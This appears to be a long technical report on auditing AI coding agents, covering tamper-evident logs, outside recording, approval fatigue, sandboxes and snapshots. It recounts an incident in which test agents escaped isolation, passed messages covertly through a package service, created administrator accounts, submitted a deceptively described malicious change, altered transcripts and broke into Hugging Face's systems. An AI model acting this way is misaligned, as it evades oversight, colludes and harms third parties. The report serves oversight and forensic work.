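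Cutting off the end of a log causes a similar problem. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity tool with a hash-chained log, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. If someone deletes the last 50 entries, the remaining entries still pass the check. Someone with full control of the log can also change an old entry and recalculate every hash after it. To detect either change, the auditor needs a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, stored where that person can't alter them.

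A digital signature offers some protection against rewriting a log. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Someone who edits the log without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the new version. This protection fails if the private key is on the same machine and the agent can read it.

### What an intact log can leave out

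Signatures and hash chains can show that a log hasn't changed since the recorder wrote it, but not that it was accurate or complete to begin with. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and then made its harness write false records. The chains passed verification in all 14 runs where the harness left out the model's reply and all 14 where it added a sentence the model had never produced.

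Records can also have gaps when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, the records of 19 of 28 ordinary runs were missing tool calls for this reason or a similar one.

Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second record outside the harness. One part logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other logged the processes that started and the files that changed on the machine. They then compared this record with the harness's own. The harness had left out any event that appeared only in the outside record, and had altered or invented any event that appeared only in its own. The comparison caught all 28 false records.

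A stricter test fixed the comparison rules before any records were collected. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and did not flag any entries as altered or invented in 84 unaltered records.

Both parts of the outside record, the log of model traffic and the log of processes, were necessary. In another experiment, added software changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the harness's record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false results. The log of processes still had each test's exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded, and these codes exposed all 11 false results.

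These runs lasted seven minutes at most and took place in a controlled environment. For the nightly refresh, the team would need outside recording on all three machines, and the recorder on the build server would have to keep running for months. Few teams are likely to have such recording. Dai and colleagues had a language model check the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record outsiders could verify without trusting the framework. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16.

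Zhao similarly recommends comparing an agent's log with another record that no relevant action can bypass. For email, that can be the mail gateway's log. Cron has no such gateway, because an administrator can edit the table files without using the `crontab` program. A Linux audit rule that watches the directory that holds those files would record changes made either way.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

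An agent that runs with sam's permissions can probably edit any log that sam can edit and recalculate the hashes. The simplest defence is to send each entry to another machine as soon as the event happens. The sender should be able to add entries there, but not change or delete them.

Dai and colleagues enforced this separation in the stricter test. The software that wrote the outside record had its own database accounts, and the harness could reach the network only through the logging proxy. No attempt to connect without the proxy succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

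Separate storage doesn't guarantee that new entries will keep arriving. An agent with administrator rights on the build server can turn off the program that sends them. Entries already sent would survive, and a gap would be visible if the server normally sends a numbered message every minute. But Bindschaedler and colleagues note that nobody can rely on new entries from a machine after an attacker has taken full control of it.

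Moving the log away from the agent doesn't protect it from the people who run the log server. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an organisation keeps an append-only log within its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the organisation. One possible check is to compare the log with the model provider's copy of each call. Dai and colleagues retrieved all 708 such copies from the stricter test, and every one matched their own record exactly. The copies cover only what passed between the harness and the model, so they couldn't confirm a change to the cron table.

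How much of this a team needs depends on who might dispute the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage enough for an internal audit. They recommend a blockchain only when the parties haven't agreed on someone to trust with the evidence. They estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost only $2.30 on a low-cost network. The main objection to a blockchain is that it wouldn't help a colleague find out why a script runs at 2 a.m.

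Permanent logs can also preserve things that a company needs to delete, such as a password an agent printed by accident. Removing an entry would break the chain of hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that makes authorisation decisions for agents on a separate machine, computes the hashes from a fingerprint of the content instead of the original. The company can then erase the content and still verify the chain, but someone could work out a guessable password from its fingerprint.

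### NovaFabric

NovaFabric combines many of these methods. It saves each agent run as a folder of files containing the model calls, tool calls and other events. It can then seal the folder with a signature, a timestamp from an outside service and an entry in an append-only log. If anyone edits a file after sealing, verification fails.

Its format for events includes a run identifier, the parent run's identifier, the machine's name and W3C trace context. In principle, this is what the colleague would need to connect the laptop session to the job on the build server. Seyedkazemi Ardebili labels every feature by how finished it is, and most of the features for several machines are less mature:

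| Feature | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recording and sealing a run on one machine | Works |
| Running recorded commands in containers and batch queues | Experimental |
| Showing parent and child runs as a tree | Experimental |
| Counting the child records and closing the parent's record | Tested code that the recorder doesn't yet call |
| Linking records between organisations that share no infrastructure | Design only |

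The unused code in the fourth row is probably the most important gap for an auditor. NovaFabric can list the child records it has, but normal recording doesn't check whether all the expected ones have arrived.

The software's 16,721 test functions are reassuring evidence that it follows its specification, but they don't show whether auditors reach correct conclusions with it. A companion paper evaluates an earlier version, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that the current report contains no evidence from independent users.

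NovaFabric's recording also has two weaknesses. First, if part of the recorder fails, the agent keeps working and NovaFabric notes the missing events in a separate file. This is sensible for production work, but a sealed record can be incomplete as a result. Second, the recorded program writes to its own folder until it exits. NovaFabric then removes suspicious links and special files before sealing the folder, so the seal can't prove that the program left its ordinary files unchanged.

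For the nightly refresh, NovaFabric could record the agent's session on the laptop. It would record the 2 a.m. job only if the team also ran `refresh.sh` under NovaFabric on the build server.

### Agentic Process Evidence

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a way to connect agent sessions to the code they produce. Both work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing packages, and the design depends on a storage registry of that general kind. It would work like this:

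1. A collector saves a log of each agent session, including prompts, tool calls and results.
2. It uploads the logs to a registry that the agent can't alter.
3. When someone commits the code, the collector signs a statement naming the commit and the person accountable for it. The statement also includes a hash of each session log.
4. Before the code goes into use, a separate gate checks the signature and the hashes. It blocks the change if any evidence is missing.

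GitHub already does part of this for Copilot by linking commits to session logs. The proposed hashes would also let people check whether anyone had changed a log, and the format isn't limited to one company's agent.

JFrog has published the specification, but Kainan and Hershman describe the components and don't report running them. Their paper doesn't report how many sessions the collector captures or how often the gate makes mistakes. They acknowledge that a signature doesn't show that the collector received every session or that every record is true.

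The proposal would help the colleague most if they started from `refresh.sh`. They could look up its commit, find the session log and read the command that installed the cron entry. Starting from the cron entry would be harder, because they could search the proposed registry for sessions by commit, tool, harness or model, but not by the machine a session changed. A team could list the cron entry in the log format's optional field for other things a session affected, but the collector would first have to detect the change.

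## How much of the record can people check?

If the team had set up the nightly refresh with outside recording on all three machines and logs that the agent couldn't alter, somebody would still have to read those logs. Developers skip much of what their agents produce even in ordinary work, and an incident in July 2026 produced far more text than its investigators could read.

### What developers look at

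Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work at least once a week. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits and standing instructions before a task
- planning the task together with the agent
- watching the agent work
- reviewing the result

Participants talked most about reviewing, but they rarely watched an agent work. Most never chose to read its reasoning while it ran, and the few who looked at its reasoning or action log only skimmed. One said of everything between the plan and the result, "I don't care what it does in between." They were more likely to notice an unusually long run than anything in the log.

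Some reviewed strictly. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. But whenever an agent fixes a problem, it may also change something else, so a careful reviewer has to go through the whole change again. The developers saved time with four shortcuts, each of which could miss something in the nightly refresh:

| Shortcut | What it could miss |
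|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | The helper process, if the agent discovered only later that it needed one |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct | A cron entry for 2 p.m. instead of 2 a.m. |
| Skimming the output, the agent's reasons or its summary | The second copy of the cloud machine's address, in the cron entry |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar technology | Any mistake with cron, if the engineer has never used it |

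The study covered code review, so the right-hand column is hypothetical. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for code, where tests catch some of what a skimming reader misses, but few teams have tests for a cron table or a startup file.

Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Watching agents probably becomes more useful but less practical as their tasks get longer.

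### Approving commands one at a time

A permission prompt stops the agent until the user answers, but the user can approve it without looking closely. At launch, Claude Code asked before every shell command, file change and network request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

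The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that human approval isn't working as intended, though Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* takes it as a sign of this. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%.

A test by Anthropic is much better evidence because it measured how people responded to dangerous commands. According to the blog Hyrax, people blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

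Fatigue seems to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why people missed about five in six dangerous commands at the start, when they had little reason to be tired. Some may not have recognised the danger from the command's text, which can be as uninformative as `./setup.sh`.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. This fits the interviews, in which developers put real effort into planning. People seem much more willing to argue with an agent about its plan than to check each step as the agent carries it out.

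In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and it reports that companies using the automatic mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The test results still deserve some weight, because they show that Anthropic had been relying on a safeguard that failed. The classifier can't completely replace that safeguard, since it let 116 of the dangerous commands through.

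Approval records are weaker evidence than they look. A log entry that records sam's approval of the `crontab` command shows that the agent didn't hide the command from sam, but not that sam read or understood it. If the classifier approved the command, it's possible that nobody saw it, and the auditor has to judge from the original request whether sam wanted the job.

Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to step in when something looks wrong instead of checking every step. This works when an agent is visibly repeating itself, but users are unlikely to interrupt it over an inconspicuous edit to `~/.zshrc`.

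### What OpenAI noticed, and when

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Two groups have since described in detail how they worked out what happened.

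Much of the activity went through Artifactory, a service that supplied the agents with software packages. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used Artifactory as a message board. In its technical report, OpenAI lists what its staff noticed along the way:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board |
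| June 27 | A security tool reported a scan of the internal network; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | After Artifactory failed, responders found an unauthorised account, repositories and plugins, and changes to the configuration | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it; cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
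| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual requests involving identities and permissions | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and began cleaning up |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and compared evidence |

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, after the first three of these signals. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

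A code review can't show the kind of state found on July 5. The plugins were scripts that extended Artifactory and let the agents run commands on it. OpenAI's later timeline lists two administrator accounts that agents created within nine minutes of each other on June 26, nine days before the responders investigated.

Responders found this state on the day they looked for it, but understanding it took much longer. They found the message board on June 27, yet OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6 the leaders in charge of detection and response still weren't aware of its existence or significance. OpenAI removed the access it had found and restarted the tests. On July 8 agents created a new board using a different feature of the same service, and the next alert came eleven days later.

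Hindsight makes it easy to judge the responders too harshly. A network scan is less surprising in a test of hacking ability than elsewhere, and several of the failures look like ordinary engineering lapses, such as a login that many test runs shared. But OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

The link to Hugging Face came from matching details in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. In its own investigation, it had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the outside account where the agents kept files. Neither company could have established the link as quickly from its own logs alone.

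The clean-up gives some idea of how much the agents had left behind. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers. The day before, agents running a different model had found key material that earlier agents left in Artifactory's cache, and used it to regain administrator access.

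### Reconstructing the agents' actions

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files. The investigators' software found about 6,000 files and about 63,000 separate messages in the entries.

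They didn't have all this at the start:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's estimate |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had assembled the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it added every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the main board. The investigators could then see the surrounding activity as well as the most suspicious parts, and they substantially expanded and revised their report.

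To measure coverage, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more, it found an agent or script that had probably written the message, but not the action. It couldn't trace the last message to any agent.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. That may well be right, but with 99 successes in a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 94.6% to nearly 100%. The test also doesn't cover the other channels that the investigators know agents used. Their scans suggest that these carried a small minority of the messages.

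An ordinary team could use the same method. It would pick a random sample of items on its machines, such as cron entries, accounts and recently changed files, and try to find the command that created each one. If it finds the command for only 60 of 100 items in the transcripts and shell histories, a search of those records will miss a great deal.

#### Working out the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover the missing times within its limits on time and computing. The investigators therefore looked for points where an agent had seen the current time, for example by running the `date` command, and estimated the times in between.

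Suppose an agent saw the clock at times t₁ and t₂, with n steps in the transcript between them. The estimated time of the action k steps after the first clock reading is:

t = t₁ + (k ÷ n) × (t₂ − t₁)

If the readings are 14:00 and 14:20, with 40 steps between them, the tenth step gets an estimated time of 14:05. This estimate assumes that every step took equally long. If the fourth step was a 15-minute build and the others were quick, the tenth step happened at about 14:16.

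The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without a clock reading. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

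This recovery work is impressive, but a harness could easily have recorded the same information. The recovery was good enough to establish how the incident developed over six days, but it wouldn't settle whether an approval came four seconds before an action or one second after it.

#### Gaps in the record

Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. When a container reset, the latest part of its transcript disappeared, and some transcripts seem to end early. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI, by contrast, says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

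The investigators depended on OpenAI for their data. They could ask for more, and OpenAI often provided it, but they couldn't search its systems themselves or run the model responsible for most of the incident. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

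### How long would it take to read everything?

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word. If each transcript contained a million tokens, the calculation would be:

1,000,000 tokens × 0.75 = 750,000 words per transcript

750,000 words × 1,300 transcripts = 975 million words

975 million words ÷ 250 words a minute = 3.9 million minutes, or 65,000 hours

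One person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 32 years to read all the text. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have 180 hours, enough to read about 0.3% of it.

The estimate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. A million tokens is probably too low, since Wijk and colleagues write that the transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. Code and logs contain fewer words per token than prose, but they are slower to read. Reading at 250 words a minute suits an ordinary article and leaves no time for checking. But a sensible reader would skip repeated output. Even if these adjustments cut the total to a tenth, it would still be 6,500 hours.

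Ordinary use is easier to check. Khan and Kumar K S studied an Intel developer whose sessions included 20,577 tool executions between April and October. Checking each one for ten seconds would take about 57 hours, or roughly two hours a week. A person could do that, although the interviews suggest few would. Ten seconds is enough to read a short command but not to judge the script it runs.

Reading a random sample would take less time, but it works better for common problems than for rare ones. An auditor who checks 100 of those 20,577 executions has about a 0.5% chance of seeing any particular one, such as the command that installed a cron entry. The cron table itself may have only five lines. So it makes sense to start with the machine's present state, which is often short enough to read in full, and then search the transcripts for an explanation of anything odd.

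That approach wouldn't have been enough for the July incident. People could have learned from a list of accounts that somebody had created 22 administrators, but not how roughly 1,200 agents came to cooperate or what the agents were trying to achieve.

### Can AI do the reading?

The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, often by directing many subagents. The investigators ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to warn a human. The model picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance. Other agents then summarised the results, and the investigators read a small selection of the original text.

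OpenAI supplied the model for free, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth of credits. That is expensive for six days' work, but paying people $50 an hour for 65,000 hours would cost $3.25 million and take far too long. Wijk and colleagues say a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available.

AI readers are most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. An AI reader may have to search more than a thousand transcripts to find the action that wrote a message, but a person can then compare the command with the message in a minute or two. The investigators could also measure the accuracy of the estimated times, even though AI agents had done much of the work on the method. In cases like these, it matters less whether the model is trustworthy in general.

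An agent's motives are harder to check. The investigators found that messages and fragments of reasoning made little sense without a lot of surrounding text. To judge whether an agent meant to deceive someone, a person may have to read nearly as much as the model did.

#### Why the investigators distrusted their AI agents

Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that the analysis contains other errors they never caught.

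The agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. An investigator who relied on many such summaries could form too favorable a view of the agents' behavior, even if every stated fact was correct.

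The most awkward problem was that about 5% of the agents involved in the incident were running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were asking a model to report on misconduct by other copies of itself. They saw no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, though two different models can still make the same mistakes. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues already gives the same prompt to two agents and feels more confident when they agree.

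The AI agents also produced a reading problem of their own, because they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, that is:

500,000 words ÷ 250 words a minute = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours

This is far less than 65,000 hours, and three people could in principle have read all of it. But the investigators also had to check the analysis, request data, question OpenAI's researchers and write a report. For three of the twelve searches, they didn't have time to make much use of the results from the full set of transcripts.

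Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. Nobody had enough time, so without the agents, people would have read almost none of the record. Wijk and colleagues were probably right to use them, but many of the report's numbers are best treated as estimates. Even the figure of about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face comes from a GPT-5.6 Sol search.

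#### Reading while the agents are still working

AI can also read agents' reasoning and actions as they happen. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, if it had been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

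When a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. A person can read about 7,500 words in that time, or 10,000 tokens, which is 1% of a million-token transcript, so the decision depends heavily on which passages the monitor selects. Pausing when in doubt is a good rule here because it doesn't require anybody to understand the whole transcript first.

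### Testing AI auditors with planted errors

The July investigation couldn't measure what share of problems its AI readers missed, because nobody knew how many problems there were. A test with planted errors can measure that share. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on their own system for scientific data analysis. The system saves every query with its results and, where there is code, a copy of the code at that point. A separate audit agent can search these records and answer a scientist's questions about them.

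The researchers took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They then asked an audit agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones, and repeated the test with five different selections of claims. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged claims that were false, with recall R, the share of false claims that the agent flagged:

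F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The audit agent scored 0.965 out of 1, but 0.268 when it had the report and none of the records. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.67. The agent therefore probably scored 0.268 because it flagged few claims when it had no evidence, as a careful auditor should.

The same model did worse with the records of two other research systems, and some of its mistakes show why. In one report, the researchers raised a figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the summary in the records only pointed to the file containing the true value. In another report, the researchers deleted a warning about a flaw in the method. All three audits missed the deletion, because the evidence was spread over several experiments.

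The nightly refresh has the same problem, because its evidence is spread over three machines and nothing on any of them points to the others.

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an audit agent helps people. Eight reviewers had an hour to find planted errors in a research paper, and four of them had an audit agent:

| Result | Paper and code only | With audit agent and full records |
|---|---|---|
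| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The second group also had records that the first group lacked, so we can't tell from this test how much of the improvement came from the agent. The 19 reported problems that matched no planted error could be false alarms or real mistakes in the paper. At least one reviewer checked the agent's work and disputed an error it had reported, citing evidence from a figure. The agent then withdrew the error.

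An audit agent also found a problem that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, which would have made its results look better than they were. The audit agent traced the data to a particular round of work. The researchers returned to the checkpoint just before that round, tightened the restrictions and reran the later rounds. Auditors of coding agents need something close to this, a way to trace an unwanted action to the moment it happened and undo its consequences.

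All the planted errors contradicted something in the records, so the auditor had something to find. Real problems don't always leave a contradiction. Anthropic points out that if hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into sending out private files, the log may contain only a successful, permitted request. Queen and colleagues also tested claims about research results, not the state of machines.

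An AI model could still help the colleague who inherited the nightly refresh. If the agent had scheduled the job for 2 p.m., the transcript would contain both the request for a nightly job and a cron entry for the afternoon, and a model could well detect the conflict. The colleague could confirm it by checking one line of the cron table. But a model that read only the transcript would miss any later changes on the server.

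## Can the work be arranged so that less needs auditing?

The colleague has a lot to search because the agent could leave things in many places. AI can help read the records, but a team can also limit where an agent's changes end up. The team can have the agent work on a machine that the team later deletes, build its machines from reviewed files, save a snapshot after each step, or refuse any scheduled job that lacks an owner or an end date.

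### Disposable machines

A disposable sandbox is a container or virtual machine that exists for one task, like the temporary machines that GitHub's Copilot agent uses. When the team deletes it, only named outputs remain, such as a pull request. An auditor then only has to check those outputs and anything the agent changed outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company arrived at this design for its hosted agents. At first, the harness, the session log and the agent's commands shared one container. If the container failed, the session was lost. To investigate a stuck session, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, which often held a customer's data.

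Anthropic then separated the harness, the sandbox and the log. The harness now treats the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a command and getting text back. If the container fails, the model receives an error and can request a new one. The log is stored outside both the harness and the sandbox, so if the harness crashes, a new harness can read the log and continue.

The change also keeps login tokens out of the agent's reach. When the agent calls an outside tool, a proxy fetches the credentials from a vault and makes the call for it. An auditor then has fewer logins to check for possible copying by the agent.

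But deleting a machine also destroys evidence. If a script sent a file to an outside server, the transfer may not be in the session log, and any trace of it on the machine is gone. The team needs to either record activity from outside the sandbox or tightly limit network access.

Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes a mode in which the sandbox can reach only listed hosts. The list can be longer than it looks, because the option that allows package downloads adds 36 hosts, including GitHub and GitLab. Anthropic warns that an agent with unrestricted access can submit forms, change data and create accounts on other sites, and that by default it does not pause for approval. Deleting the sandbox does not undo what the agent did on those sites.

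Somebody also has to delete what agents leave behind. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says the service stores the conversation, the sandbox's state and the outputs on its servers, and keeps transcripts there until the customer deletes them.

Using fresh machines doesn't have to make agents slow. In Anthropic's old design, every session waited for a container, even if it never ran a command. The harness now requests one only when needed, and the median wait for the model's first output fell by about 60%. Sessions that need a container still wait for it.

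Personal laptops are harder to replace, since engineers often run agents there because their files and tools are there. By default, local scheduled tasks in Anthropic's desktop app run on whatever is in the project folder, including unfinished edits. Users can instead give each run its own copy of the project, which protects the edits but not `~/.zshrc` or the cron table, since those are outside the project. A container on the laptop would protect those too, but the engineer would have to supply it with every tool and login the task needs.

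### Declared environments

In a declared environment, files in a repository describe what a machine should contain, and software builds the machine from them. There are several common ways to do this:

- A container image is a read-only template, usually built from a short file of instructions. Changes inside a running container go into a temporary layer that disappears with the container.
- Nix is a package manager that builds software from exact descriptions of its inputs. NixOS, a version of Linux based on it, extends this to services and system-wide scheduled jobs.
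- Infrastructure-as-code tools such as Terraform create cloud machines, networks and permissions from files.

If an agent changes a server by hand, the change disappears when the team replaces the server with a new one built from the configuration files. A tool that compares the server with the files shows the change as drift. Terraform's `plan` command, for example, lists what it would create, alter or destroy to make the two match. The files therefore serve as the baseline, and each declared setting has a commit history.

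The tool also won't remove or report changes outside what it covers. Terraform checks only the resources it manages, so it won't list a virtual machine that an agent created outside Terraform. Rebuilding NixOS in place replaces most system settings but leaves home directories and users' own cron tables alone, so sam's cron entry would survive. To be sure of removing it, the team has to replace the machine and its disk.

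Declared files are only as exact as their authors make them. Anthropic's cloud environments let users list a package without a version, so the same file can produce a different machine next month. Anthropic also doesn't keep old versions of an environment's configuration, and tells customers who change the configuration often to keep their own record.

#### When the files are too long to review

The files that declare a team's setup can run to thousands of lines, and an agent can easily add hundreds more. Reviewers normally read only the changes, but a short change can have a large effect. In Nix, a few altered lines in a lock file, which records exact versions, can replace nearly every package on the machine.

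It helps to review what a file would change as well as the file itself. Nix can list the packages that differ between two builds, and Terraform's plan lists any database it will destroy. A reviewer could still overlook that line in a long plan, so it makes sense to have software flag deletions and new permissions for closer reading.

#### When the task is to change a live system

Some tasks can't take place in a disposable copy because their purpose is to repair something that is running. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, gave 18 combinations of agent and model 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a hung database node. Each combination had three attempts at each task. Programs then checked whether the repair worked, whether it would last, and whether the agent had cleaned up:

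| Kind of check | Passed |
|---|---|
| The repair works | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
| The repair lasts, for example after a restart | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| The agent cleaned up | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it is weak evidence about cleanup in general. One task was based on a real incident at a university computing centre. In that task, agents left the marker for an open incident in place in 53 of 54 checks, even though some had restored the service.

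The durability failures matter more for declared environments. An agent repairing a network could fix the running system without updating the system's saved configuration, so a restart might undo the repair. If the team rebuilds its machines every week, the fault could return with each rebuild.

For routine work, the agent can propose a change to the declared files, and separate software can apply it. In an emergency, waiting for a review may do more harm than changing the system directly. The team can then let the agent make the repair, but keep the incident open until the same change is in the files and the next comparison shows that they match the running system.

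### Snapshots after each turn

A snapshot saves a machine's state so that someone can restore it later. For a coding agent, a natural time to take one is the end of a turn, when the model has replied and the harness has run its commands. But saving everything after every turn is wasteful, because in many turns the agent only reads files.

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, describe a system that takes a snapshot only when something has changed. It works like this:

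1. A proxy between the agent and the model watches for the agent's next request, which means that the previous turn's commands have finished.
2. An eBPF program has been recording which files the sandbox's processes create, write, rename or delete. Crab works out which of these changes still exist.
3. The sandbox's control group shows whether any processes have started and are still running, or have exited.
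4. For processes that were already running, Crab reads markers that Linux sets when a program writes to a page of memory.
5. Crab saves the files, the processes, both or neither. It does this while the agent waits for the model, and holds back the model's reply if the snapshot isn't finished.

Anything that appears and disappears between snapshots doesn't count as a change. Otherwise nearly every turn would seem to change something, since even a simple command starts a short-lived process.

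Wu and colleagues tested Crab on recorded runs from three set-ups, with 100 tasks each. Terminal-Bench has varied command-line tasks, including system administration, and in SWE-Bench, agents try to fix reported problems in real software projects.

| Agent and benchmark | Turns | Nothing to save | Files only | Files and processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 14,335 | 87% | 5% | 8% |
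| iFlow-cli, Terminal-Bench | 2,063 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-Bench | 4,834 | 75% | 25% | Almost none |

In every set-up, at least 70% of turns left nothing needed for recovery. The study included only tasks that the agent had already solved. Failed runs may leave more behind, for example if an agent tries several fixes and abandons them.

Crab detected every change to files and processes in the 2,063 iFlow-cli turns, all of which the researchers labelled by hand. It wrongly reported file changes in 34 turns, but such an error only causes an unnecessary snapshot.

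The researchers also crashed each run once at a random point. Crab restored every task correctly. On Terminal-Bench, restoring only the conversation worked for 8% to 13% of tasks, and restoring the files as well worked for 28% to 42%. Auditors can also learn from this how much of a working machine's state isn't in its files.

#### The cost in speed

*DeltaBox* (2026) measured 1.07 seconds for a snapshot in E2B, a commercial sandbox service, and 0.84 seconds in another system, CubeSandbox. The median turn in Wu and colleagues' Terminal-Bench recordings took 3.34 seconds. If the agent had to wait for an E2B snapshot after a turn of that length, the added time would be:

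1.07 ÷ 3.34 ≈ 0.32, or about a third

The two measurements come from different machines, so this is only a rough estimate. Running many sandboxes on one computer makes the slowdown worse. With 96 sandboxes, saving everything after every turn made Claude Code's tasks take 3.78 times as long. Crab stayed within 1.9% of the time the same tasks took with no snapshots and no crash. For one engineer with one agent, simple snapshots may well be fast enough.

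#### Can a recovery tool serve as an audit tool?

Crab checks what each turn left on the machine, and a transcript contains no such check. The text of the commands is a poor substitute, because any script can start a background process, yet only 1% of the 12,483 shell commands in the recordings contained the syntax for starting one. In the Claude Code runs, an auditor looking for leftovers in the sandbox could have skipped 87% of the turns.

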